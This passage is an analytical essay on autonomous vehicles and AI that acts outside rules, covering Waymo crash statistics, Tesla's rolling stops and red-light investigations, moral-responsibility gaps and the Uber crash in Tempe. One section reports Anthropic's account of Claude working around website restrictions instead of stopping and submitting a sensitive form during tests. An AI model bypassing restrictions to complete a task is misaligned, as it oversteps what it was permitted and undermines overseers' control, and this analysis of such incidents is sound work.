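The confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes. For n Waymo crashes, the interval runs from the ratio divided by a factor of e<sup>1.96/√n</sup> to the ratio multiplied by that factor. For 64 crashes the factor is 1.28, which gives a narrow range. For the three cyclist crashes it is 3.1, so around cyclists the cars might be much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers.

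Goodall found that other vehicles often hit automated cars from behind, but this may not apply to Waymo's cars. They seem to be hit from behind less often than cars driven by humans, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

Teoh and colleagues excluded 308 Waymo incidents that they judged too minor to count. The finding depends on that judgement, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Waymo's cars would have matched the human rate with about 203 crashes, which would mean that 139 of the exclusions were mistakes. Across all companies, the police had some involvement in 16% of the excluded incidents. If that share held for Waymo and all of those incidents should have been counted, Waymo's rate would still be 44% lower than the human rate.

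Differences in where the cars drive are harder to allow for. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. The human figures for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. Without mileage for each kind of road, nobody can work out how much of the gap these differences explain. The injury figures have another bias, because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed had no one inside who could be injured.

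The comparison is also not fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage. Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for such studies. The comparison covers only Waymo because other companies publish little or no mileage. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests this difference may reflect inconsistent standards for what drivers must report to the police.

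Streetsblog USA mainly objects that the human driver is a "way too low" bar. Teoh and colleagues make a similar point themselves. Human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car that beats the average isn't necessarily safe, or even as good as a careful driver.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's newer figures cover more than five times the distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that, according to the company's September update, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles. An 82% reduction implies about 185 crashes, compared with 1,026 for human drivers.

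That is about 0.7 per million miles for Waymo and 3.8 for people. Both rates are roughly two and a half times those in the IIHS study, but the ratio between them is nearly the same. This could be because Waymo's researchers have usually added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total, while Teoh and colleagues removed minor incidents from Waymo's. Since these opposite corrections lead to nearly the same ratio, reporting habits are less likely to have produced it.

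Insurance claims provide a third kind of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study published by Waymo of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers in general, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the benefit doesn't come from comparing new cars with old ones.

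### Why an absence of deaths proves little at first

No driverless Waymo car was in a fatal crash during the IIHS study period. To see how little that proves, suppose the true rate is p fatal crashes per mile. The chance of driving N miles without one is then about e<sup>−pN</sup>. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

p = ln 20 / N ≈ 3 / N

For 50 million miles, this upper bound is six fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the study areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. If the rate for Waymo's cars had been nearly three times the human rate, they would still have had a one-in-20 chance of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. If it had equaled the human rate, the chance would have been one in three.

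The cars would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to rule out the human rate. That rate counts each vehicle involved in a fatal crash, so a crash between two vehicles counts twice. National statistics usually count deaths per mile, which gives a lower rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. To rule out that rate, a fleet would need 214 to 273 million miles without a death.

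Waymo has now driven about that far, but in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed someone. One fatal crash changes the 3 in the formula to 4.7, which raises the required distance to between 340 and 430 million miles. Each further fatal crash increases the distance again, regardless of who was at fault.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes less time to collect enough data to compare them. Waymo reports that through March 2026 its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, or 47 fewer. That works out to three crashes instead of 50. The low count may be partly luck, but even if the cars' true rate would normally lead to nine crashes, it would still be 82% below the human rate.

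### Why the cars crash less

In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Teoh offers some simple reasons for Waymo's safety record. The cars don't get distracted or drunk, and "to our knowledge, they don't speed". Drink-driving and speeding are offences, so at least part of the benefit probably comes from obeying rules that people break. Supporters of the second position could therefore cite this record as easily as supporters of the first.

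The kinds of crash that Waymo avoids fit this explanation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a Waymo study of 56.7 million miles in which collisions between vehicles at junctions fell the most. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts the reduction at 96%. Red lights and priority rules matter most at junctions. But a car that reacts quickly to other people's mistakes would also avoid many of these collisions, whether or not it followed the rules itself.

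To learn whether departures from the rules help, it makes sense to look at the departures themselves.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla provides an unusually clear example of a programmed departure. In 2020 it began to let some cars roll through stop signs. These cars ran a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers and controls the speed while a driver supervises. A car could do this only if it was travelling at 5.6 mph or less, every road at the junction had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, after NHTSA raised concerns, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars and switched the feature off with a software update.

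Tesla's engineers knew the rule, ranked smooth driving above it, and wrote down the conditions under which the car could break it. The design resembles the third position, except that nobody with authority over traffic law had agreed to the exception.

Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the rolling-stop feature. The 3/N rule applies to stop signs as well as to miles, so after a million rolling stops without a crash, the true risk could still be as high as three crashes per million stops. To decide whether that risk was acceptable, NHTSA would also need to know the risk of stopping fully at the same junctions. In both cases, crash counts miss some of the software's errors because a supervising driver brakes in time.

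### Running red lights

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. The investigation began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Insurance Journal, 2025). In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light at a junction and collided with other vehicles.

According to NHTSA's summary, reproduced by the Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, people were hurt in four of the six crashes. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely before driving on. Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. EVMagz, a website about electric cars, reports that NHTSA later raised the number of reports to more than 80 and gave Tesla until 19 January 2026 to answer its questions.

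These are probably mistaken violations. Tesla had no obvious reason to want its cars to cross on red, and repeated failures at one junction suggest that the software misinterpreted something about its layout. A stopped car might mistake another lane's green light for its own. But the cars might also have recognised the red light and responded wrongly. NHTSA is asking whether FSD can "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" signals, signs and lane markings, which covers both possibilities.

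Better detection would fix the first problem, but to fix the second, Tesla would have to change how the policy ranks a red light against whatever made the car go.

In a separate investigation, NHTSA is examining how FSD performs in poor visibility, and it has upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis. The agency's summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. These crashes are in a different category from the red-light cases, because a car can fail to detect an obstacle in poor visibility without breaking any specific traffic rule.

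Calculating an accident rate from the reports requires knowing how far the cars drove with FSD on and how often the driver stepped in. Tesla has published comparisons with human driving, but a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found the analysis behind them weak and misleading.

### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo's effort to make its cars "confidently assertive", which Bindley reported in 2025, covers several kinds of behaviour. Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck is either a rule conflict or a deliberate departure, while moving off promptly at a green light breaks no rule. In many of the cases where the cars passed school buses, they broke the rules by mistake.

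The change to assertive driving allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The IIHS data end in 2024, before Bindley's report, and about four fifths of the 271 million miles in Waymo's September 2026 update came later. If assertive driving had made the cars much more dangerous, their safety advantage over human drivers should have shrunk. Their rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human rate in Waymo's study of its first 7.1 million driverless miles, and 82% below it in the September update.

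That makes a large increase in danger unlikely, but there could still have been a small one, because much else changed at the same time. Waymo moved into new cities, began driving on motorways and kept updating its software. It also revises the methods behind its published comparisons, so percentages from different years are not strictly comparable. Assertive driving could have prevented some crashes, or it could have caused extra ones that improvements elsewhere outweighed.

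### A learned controller in a chemical plant

Industrial control has also produced measured results, mostly about efficiency. In early 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR let a learned controller run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. The controller adjusted the valves of a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had been setting these valves by hand because conventional control programs couldn't cope with changes such as sudden rain, which cools the column.

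The controller kept the liquid level and product quality within their limits. JSR adopted it permanently after about a year, and the two companies reported that it used about 40% less steam than the operators had.

This is good evidence that a learned policy can handle conditions for which nobody wrote a rule, but not that departing from rules prevents accidents, because the controller had no reason to break any. It was free to choose valve settings only within limits that engineers had fixed, much as ACAS X chooses among manoeuvres that pilots may already make. The period was also short for judging safety. By the 3/N rule, a year without an accident is compatible with a true rate of up to three a year, which is far more than would be acceptable at any chemical plant.

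### AI agents that worked around restrictions

The evidence on how general-purpose AI agents use this freedom is less encouraging. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, did things on real websites that it should not have done. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and in others it submitted a sensitive form.

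Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic told the agencies and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Working around a restriction is a deliberate departure if the model recognised it as a rule, and a mistaken violation if the model took it for a technical fault. If the model did recognise the rule, it decided for itself to rank something else above it, since Anthropic calls these actions unintended. The form submissions are harder to classify. If nobody had specified whether the model could submit forms on real websites, the rules did not cover them, although an instruction not to cause trouble for strangers hardly needs to be written down.

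The argument for letting a car cross a solid line is that obeying the rule would hurt someone. Claude seems to have used its workarounds mainly to finish a task. An agent trained to complete tasks may well use any freedom it has to complete them, and a car trained to make progress might likewise cross the line to make progress.

Anthropic's cases don't show how often its model takes unintended actions. A company that searches its records for such actions will find some, but calculating the rate requires knowing how many tasks the model attempted and how often it correctly stopped at a restriction. To compare the model with a stricter agent, Anthropic would also need to count the harm that stopping caused, such as work left half done.

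### Comparing departures with obedience

A fleet can have an excellent average safety record even if its departures from the rules are dangerous, because they make up so little of its driving. Suppose a car comes up behind a stationary vehicle on a road with a solid line once every 1,000 miles, and that waiting leads to a crash once in 100,000 times and passing once in 10,000. Always passing would then be ten times as dangerous as always waiting, but would add only nine crashes per 100 million miles.

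A fleet that always waits would then have 0.01 crashes of this kind per million miles, and a fleet that always passes would have 0.1. If the first fleet's total is 1.28 crashes per million miles, as Waymo's was, the second fleet's total is 1.37. Passing would be ten times as dangerous as waiting, but the second fleet would still crash 66% less often than human drivers. The total would also barely change if passing were ten times safer, so it is little help in judging which choice is safer.

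A better comparison would count occasions when a car could pass a stationary vehicle, instead of miles driven. Whenever a car is behind a stationary vehicle and its monitor has classified the opposite lane as clear, the software would randomly assign the car to wait or pass. Both groups would then contain much the same mixture of streets, weather and traffic. The company could run the trial where crossing into the opposite lane is lawful, as it sometimes is in Britain, or where a regulator has given permission. A lawful crossing carries the same physical risk as an unlawful one, except that an unlawful one may surprise other drivers more.

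Researchers would compare the cars according to what the software chose, even if the car then did something else. A car may start to pass, then drop back when a lorry appears. If researchers counted that attempt as waiting, the record of passing would omit the most dangerous attempts. They would also have to count harm to everyone nearby. A waiting car might delay an ambulance or lead the driver behind it to overtake blind, and neither would appear in the car's own crash record.

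Some of the stationary vehicles would have been waiting in a queue. Attempts to pass them should stay in the passing group, because a fleet in ordinary use would make the same mistakes. But researchers should use the camera images to mark these attempts, so they can tell whether passing is dangerous in itself or only when the car fails to detect a queue. Danger in passing itself would be evidence against allowing the departure at all, while danger only after missed queues would be evidence of a problem with the car's detector.

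The number of occasions needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 · (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a crash when waiting and when passing. The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. With the risks above, the trial needs about 213,000 occasions in total. At about four million miles a week, Waymo's cars would meet 4,000 such occasions a week and finish in about a year. If Waymo instead made half of its fleet assertive and compared the two halves' total crash rates, it would need about 25 years to detect the same difference.

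Even the one-year version would cause about ten extra crashes if passing were that dangerous. A sensible trial would begin in simulation and then count near misses on the road, such as an oncoming driver having to brake hard. If near misses were 100 times as common as crashes in both groups, a few days would reveal the tenfold difference. If passing were only twice as dangerous as waiting, detecting the difference would take about 23 years by counting crashes and about 12 weeks by counting near misses. This method works only if near misses predict crashes. They may not for a car that can pass neatly through narrow gaps, because it may record many near misses and hardly ever hit anything.

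Other drivers may also learn that robotaxis cross solid lines and slow down when they see one waiting. That would make passing safer for the whole fleet, including cars that cross when they shouldn't. To measure this effect, the company would have to assign whole districts to one policy for months at a time and do far more driving.

This kind of trial suits departures that happen often and leave time to choose, but not a car that might mount the pavement to avoid a child, since nobody could justify choosing at random whether to hit the child. Such events are also too rare and varied to split into two groups. Researchers would have to reconstruct each one in simulation, and the answer would depend on how the simulator modelled people's movements.

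## Whether anyone is morally responsible for the outcome

Even a fleet that crashes far less often than human drivers will sometimes hurt someone. Suppose a driverless car crosses the solid line to pass the stalled van and hits a motorcyclist it failed to detect. If a human driver had pulled out without looking properly, the motorcyclist could blame that driver. It is less clear whom to blame when the car is driverless, because the passenger only asked for a ride and the engineers were not there.

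Moral responsibility here means deserving blame for the outcome. Compensation is a separate question, because the law can make a company pay for harm that was nobody's fault.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody could justly be blamed.

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
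2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has this control. The operator has it while the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
3. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it learns in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict it well enough to control it.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that people lack.
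5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

It follows that for some harms, no one will be to blame. Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. If it burns normally and sets fire to the house, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

Matthias accepts that blameless accidents are nothing new. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and the public bears the loss. In his new case, the rover steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and later misjudges some ground that looks similar. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can point out that the method was sound and that the rover gathered the misleading experience on Mars.

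The third premise is the weakest. It fits machines that keep learning in use, but many driverless cars run a fixed policy that the maker can test for as long as it likes. Matthias replies in effect that testing is the only way to find out what a neural network has learned, so the maker never knows all of it. That is true, but controlling something doesn't require predicting everything it will do. An owner can keep a dog on a lead without knowing when it will lunge at a cyclist.

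### The control and knowledge conditions

Burton and colleagues, in *Mind the Gaps*, divide the first premise into two conditions that go back to Aristotle. The *control condition* requires that the action reflect the person's intentions, and the *epistemic condition* requires that the person understood the action and its likely consequences. Someone who fails either condition doesn't deserve blame, but ignorance that results from negligence is no excuse.

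A carmaker can fail the control condition for moral responsibility because nobody may be able to take the wheel, and because it could not specify everything it intended the car to do. It can fail the epistemic condition because it can't foresee how the car will behave on a busy street, and often can't explain the behaviour afterwards. It may not know what the car should have done when an obstacle blocked the lane and passing it meant crossing a solid line. The responsibility gap is narrower for AI Clinician because a doctor makes the final decision.

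To narrow the gap, Burton and colleagues suggest *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revise either until the two fit. A design team with no financial stake in the answer would apply the method to borderline cases found in simulation. The team might first judge that a car may pass the stalled van because the road is clear. It might then notice that the same principle would let the car overtake every cyclist, and so limit the principle to stationary vehicles.

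The manufacturer would then have a definite intention and a better idea of what to expect. It would also be easier to blame, since the decision to pass the van would clearly be its own. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover harm from changes after the design phase.

### Doubts about the gap

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks when, if ever, a responsibility gap would occur. He defines such a gap as a case where a system's autonomy means that nobody is responsible for what it did.

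Königs imagines an engineer who sends out a vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict, without trying to anticipate the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame, even though she couldn't have predicted the particular accident. The same goes for anyone who ignores a known danger or intends the harm. A responsibility gap can therefore occur only when everybody took reasonable care. Königs challenges people who believe in the gap to name human conduct that is blameless when an autonomous machine does the damage but would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine had done it.

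One answer is to compare the machine with a human driver instead. Königs discusses Himmelreich's definition, under which a responsibility gap exists if nobody is responsible for what the machine did, but a person who did the same thing would have been. The motorcyclist's case seems to fit, because a driver who pulled out without looking properly would be to blame, but a careful manufacturer whose car makes the same error may not be.

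Königs objects that whether the driver would be responsible depends on details that the definition leaves open. That is fair, but one can fill them in, for instance by imagining a sober, healthy driver with the same view of the road. Replacing that driver with software does then make a difference, because bad driving is no longer anyone's carelessness. Many people would happily accept that in return for fewer crashes.

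Königs thinks that responsibility gaps, if they exist, need not worry us much. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that it makes no sense to believe in a responsibility gap and be indifferent to it. The dispute is partly about words, since Königs had already noted that if "gap" meant a problematic absence of responsibility, he would say that there are no gaps.

Others deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard argues this in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, and a Cambridge handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

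Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the term "responsibility gap" covers four problems, which concern culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin on a remote agent's advice could raise all four. Culpability concerns whether anyone deserves blame. Moral accountability concerns whether the people involved can explain what happened, and *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* connects that gap with the difficulty of tracing and explaining what complex AI systems do. Public accountability concerns whether the authorities and the public can obtain such an explanation. Active responsibility concerns whether remote agents and engineers recognise their duty to prevent the next violation.

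These problems need different remedies. Better logs might explain the agent's answer, but they wouldn't make the next agent look more carefully.

### Four kinds of action outside the rules

Matthias's argument fails for most *deliberate departures*. Tesla's engineers programmed some cars to roll through stop signs and specified the conditions, so they both controlled the behavior and knew about it. If a policy learns from human drivers to cross solid lines, the company may not have chosen that behavior, but it did choose to train the policy on human driving. If the company discovers the behavior and doesn't correct it, it has also chosen to let it continue.

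Engineers also cannot easily plead ignorance of a common *rule conflict*. Anyone who designs a car for city streets knows that a delivery truck will sooner or later block a lane beside a double yellow line. Engineers who let the network determine the car's response have still decided how the car will handle that situation.

Moral responsibility for a *mistaken violation* depends heavily on whether the same mistake has happened before. Perhaps nobody could have expected the first car to mistake another lane's green light for its own. But several of the red-light incidents involving Teslas happened at one junction in Maryland, and after the first few the company had reason to investigate that junction. Usually only the driver learns from a human driver's mistake, but a manufacturer can learn about a problem in its whole fleet from a single car's mistake. A company that collects and reads its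 incident reports therefore cannot claim ignorance for long.

An *uncovered case* gives Matthias's argument its strongest support. Suppose the van's handbrake fails, the van rolls back, and the driverless car reverses into a cyclist. Nobody had written or ranked any rule for this. The manufacturer still knew that some uncovered cases would arise, so it is fair to ask how hard it searched for them and what it provided for the ones it missed, such as rear sensors and a tested fallback. If it did all this well, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the cyclist's injury. The dispute with Königs over whether to call that a responsibility gap or an accident then returns, but it covers far fewer cases than Matthias's argument suggests.

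*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that a general-purpose AI agent may keep operating after its owner dies, or that someone may hide their control of it behind anonymous shell companies. In the second case a person is responsible, but nobody can find them.

### Blame for deploying the system

A company that deploys a system knows the system will sometimes act outside its rules, even if nobody can predict how, so perhaps deploying it is the act that deserves blame.

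In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a fully automated car factory that runs whenever a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute from other parts instead of halting, so the finished car differs from the design. If this car hurts someone, Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button entirely responsible, because they could neither foresee nor control the change. But he denies that the robots decided anything, since they only executed a program that was adaptable from the beginning.

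That suggests responsibility lies with whoever made the factory adaptable, who may not be the person who starts it. In a robotaxi, the passenger starts the journey, but the company trained the software and chose the streets where it operates.

Deploying a system that improvises isn't blameworthy in itself, because a system that never improvises hurts people too. Waymo can be practically certain that its cars will be involved in some injuries next year, and so can any large bus company. Blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable, given the available precautions and what would have happened without the cars. Waymo's overall record makes it easier to argue that the risk was reasonable, but the case is harder to make for cyclists, because the IIHS study had too few crashes to settle whether the cars are safer around them than human drivers are. A company that knew this and didn't investigate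 would be starting to resemble Königs's engineer.

Blaming the decision to deploy has the odd consequence that two companies deserve the same blame for releasing the same untested software, even if only one of their fleets hits somebody. Both were equally careless. If a company was careful, there is no bad decision to trace the injury back to. This approach therefore deals with careless companies, as Königs does, but doesn't settle whether anyone is responsible when the company was careful.

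*Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes assigning responsibility in such cases mainly to people who controlled the prerequisites of the outcome and expected to benefit from it. For a robotaxi, the company would bear far more responsibility than the passenger, who also benefits but controls little except the destination. This seems a sensible way to share burdens, but it is less clear that making money from a careful decision is a reason for blame.

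### Answering for harm without being at fault

A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. A careful driver who hits a child may feel obliged to tell the parents exactly what happened, even if nobody could have stopped in time.

Kiener (2025) builds on a similar idea and argues that AI leads to the opposite of a responsibility gap. Under what he calls *strict moral answerability*, people who had an opportunity to take precautions must answer to those affected, whether or not they did anything wrong. Many people had such an opportunity before a driverless car hit somebody, including its designers and the officials who approved it, so there may be more responsibility than people know how to handle. The danger is that each of them will blame the others.

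In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to settle, before a system acts, who must answer for what it does. They imagine a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and looking only at overall patterns would miss a reply that reveals a colleague's unpublished results. She therefore sets rules, values and limits in advance and specifies when the agent must hand a message back to her. Later she inspects the logs and revises her instructions. On their account, she must answer for what the agent does because she had this chance to take precautions.

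The instructions have to convey a person's broader purposes as well as rules for single actions. Baum and colleagues borrow the example of a car that slows, merges and yields correctly but does not reflect its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

A failure may lie in specification, translation, compliance or inspection, and a different person may have to answer for each. In the case of the stalled van, the designers might have left out the exception for stationary vehicles, or an engineer might have encoded it wrongly. The car might have failed to follow a correct exception. Or a supervisor might not have read the logs that showed earlier cars crossing with too little room.

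This works only if the person in charge has a real opportunity to prevent harm. If the research leader can write nothing more precise than "use good judgement", she has to answer for every outcome while having almost no control over them, which would make her a moral crumple zone. Baum and colleagues list the illusion of control as one of the objections they must answer.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* extends the idea to a radiologist who defers to an AI system whose reasoning they cannot check. Taking responsibility in this way is admirable, but merely announcing it takes little effort, and patients and crash victims also need somebody who can find out what happened.

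Other philosophers would leave some responsibility gaps open. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that autonomous machines can relieve people of tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss. Ryan and colleagues describe Munch's related view that a gap can protect people from unfair blame and spare them the burden of deciding.

Leaving the choice to a machine might help a driver who would otherwise have had to choose whom to hit. Danaher's argument doesn't apply to the stalled van, because a ten-minute wait isn't a tragedy. Even in a real dilemma, people may still make the choice, only earlier, when they set the machine's priorities, as German legislators did for driverless cars. Ryan and colleagues reject leaving responsibility gaps alone, because they want engineers to learn from accidents and people to know their duties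 in advance so that they aren't blamed unfairly.

### Reconstructing the crash in Tempe

The best-documented case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. According to the NTSB's *Highway Accident Report*, an operator sat in the car while Uber's software drove. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car recorded how its software classified her and the path it predicted for her.

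| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
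| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the car begins a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The NTSB found that each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its designers had not programmed it to brake hard only to soften an impact.

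The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 miles per hour. If it had immediately braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached that point at about 18 miles per hour instead of 39, and nearly half a second later. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car. The braking estimate is optimistic because it ignores the time brakes take to build up and Uber's separate limit on how quickly they could do so.

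Investigators also obtained simulations from Volvo, which built the car, and from Uber. Volvo tested its own emergency braking on 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber's test cars switched Volvo's system off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

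Several people could be held responsible for the crash, including the operator, who had been streaming a television show and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Uber had control as well, because it chose the one-second delay and had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one. It could review video of its operators but rarely did. It also had the relevant knowledge. Its software was not designed to handle jaywalking pedestrians, but Macrae notes that Uber trained its operators to watch for them and that operators regularly encountered them during testing.

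Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture. They are more hesitant about its inadequate risk analysis, because staff were under pressure to deliver and felt discouraged from raising concerns. Pressure may excuse an engineer, but not the managers who applied it. Public documents don't name those managers, so outsiders can't divide the blame among them. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. It also arises in banking crises and oil spills, and has little to do with whether a machine learns.

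### Where reconstruction falls short

The investigators in Tempe depended on Uber for the most important evidence, which was the data and a playback of what the sensors had detected. Volvo's recorders, which covered between 8 and 15 seconds, confirmed the car's movements but did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg.

Video of the crash can also lead people to judge the operator too leniently. The pedestrian first becomes visible in the recordings about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable for a human driver. But NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the video.

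Simulation can show that a different design would have prevented a crash, but that is only part of a case for blame. Volvo's test assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. Uber's test used software from six months after the crash, when its engineers knew which accident they had to prevent. The epistemic condition for moral responsibility concerns what the engineers could have known before the crash, and the evidence for that comes from documents and earlier incidents.

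To replay the original decision, investigators need the exact version of the software that made it. The company only has to keep one copy of a frozen policy, but if a car adjusts its policy after every journey, somebody has to save each version, or the one that caused the crash will be lost.

A log can also show that a network classified Herzberg as a vehicle without showing why. Some programs give explanations with their answers. The diabetes program that Ryan and colleagues are developing lists the facts that most influenced each prediction. In one example, body mass index had the most influence on a prediction about high blood pressure. A doctor can spot an obviously irrelevant factor in such a list. But the list doesn't show that the program gave each fact the right weight, and a wrong prediction can come with a list that looks just as plausible.

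AI agents that work together need more detailed records. Suppose one agent finds a password, a second uses it to log in, and a third deletes a customer's files. An activity log might list all three actions without showing which of them caused the harm. *AUDITA* (2026) therefore proposes auditing the incident, using the agents' recorded actions to work out the cause. The records would include what authority people had given each agent, so an investigator could check whether anyone had permitted the second agent to log in.

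Tempe was a fairly easy case in one respect, because the decisive errors included two explicit design choices that investigators could ask Uber about. These were to discard Herzberg's earlier movements and to wait one second before braking. If a single network had converted camera images directly into steering and braking, there might have been no such choices to find. Investigators could still replay the scene with one detail changed at a time, for instance by removing the bicycle or moving Herzberg to a crosswalk. If the car braked for her without the bicycle, they would have learned that the bicycle contributed to the failure. They would then have to find out whether anyone at the company had tested the network on a person pushing a bicycle.

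## Who is liable and who can be penalised

A cyclist hit by a driverless car needs money for treatment and lost wages, whether or not anybody deserves moral blame. Civil liability determines who has to pay. Fines, bans and prison sentences punish or stop the conduct but don't cover the cyclist's bills. Both sets of rules developed around human drivers and are hard to apply when software replaces the driver.

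### The liability gap

Suppose a courier on a delivery round carelessly knocks down a pedestrian. Under English law the courier has committed a *tort*, a civil wrong, and must compensate the pedestrian. The courier's employer is also liable, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. It matters because employers usually have money or insurance, and couriers often don't.

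If a delivery robot does the same thing, the company can't be vicariously liable, because a robot isn't a legal person and can't commit a tort. This is the core of the liability gap that Burton and colleagues describe in *Mind the Gaps*. The pedestrian can still sue the company for its own carelessness in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the robot, but a company that followed the manufacturer's guidance will rarely have been careless.

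Claims against the manufacturer fill only part of the gap. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. Burton and colleagues point out that it probably doesn't cover software supplied over the internet, and that it excuses a manufacturer if the defect arose after it supplied the product. A machine that keeps learning could develop a defect after that point.

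The gap is narrower for AI Clinician, since a patient can still sue over a doctor's negligent treatment. But if the doctor reasonably relied on the program, the patient may get no compensation, even if the program's advice would have been negligent coming from another doctor.

The gap also gives companies an incentive to replace human workers with robots, even if the robots injure more people. Suppose a firm's human couriers carelessly injure ten people a year at an average cost of £20,000, so the firm pays £200,000. It switches to robots that injure 15 people a year, only two of whom can show that the firm itself was careless. The firm now pays £40,000, although the total harm has risen to £300,000.

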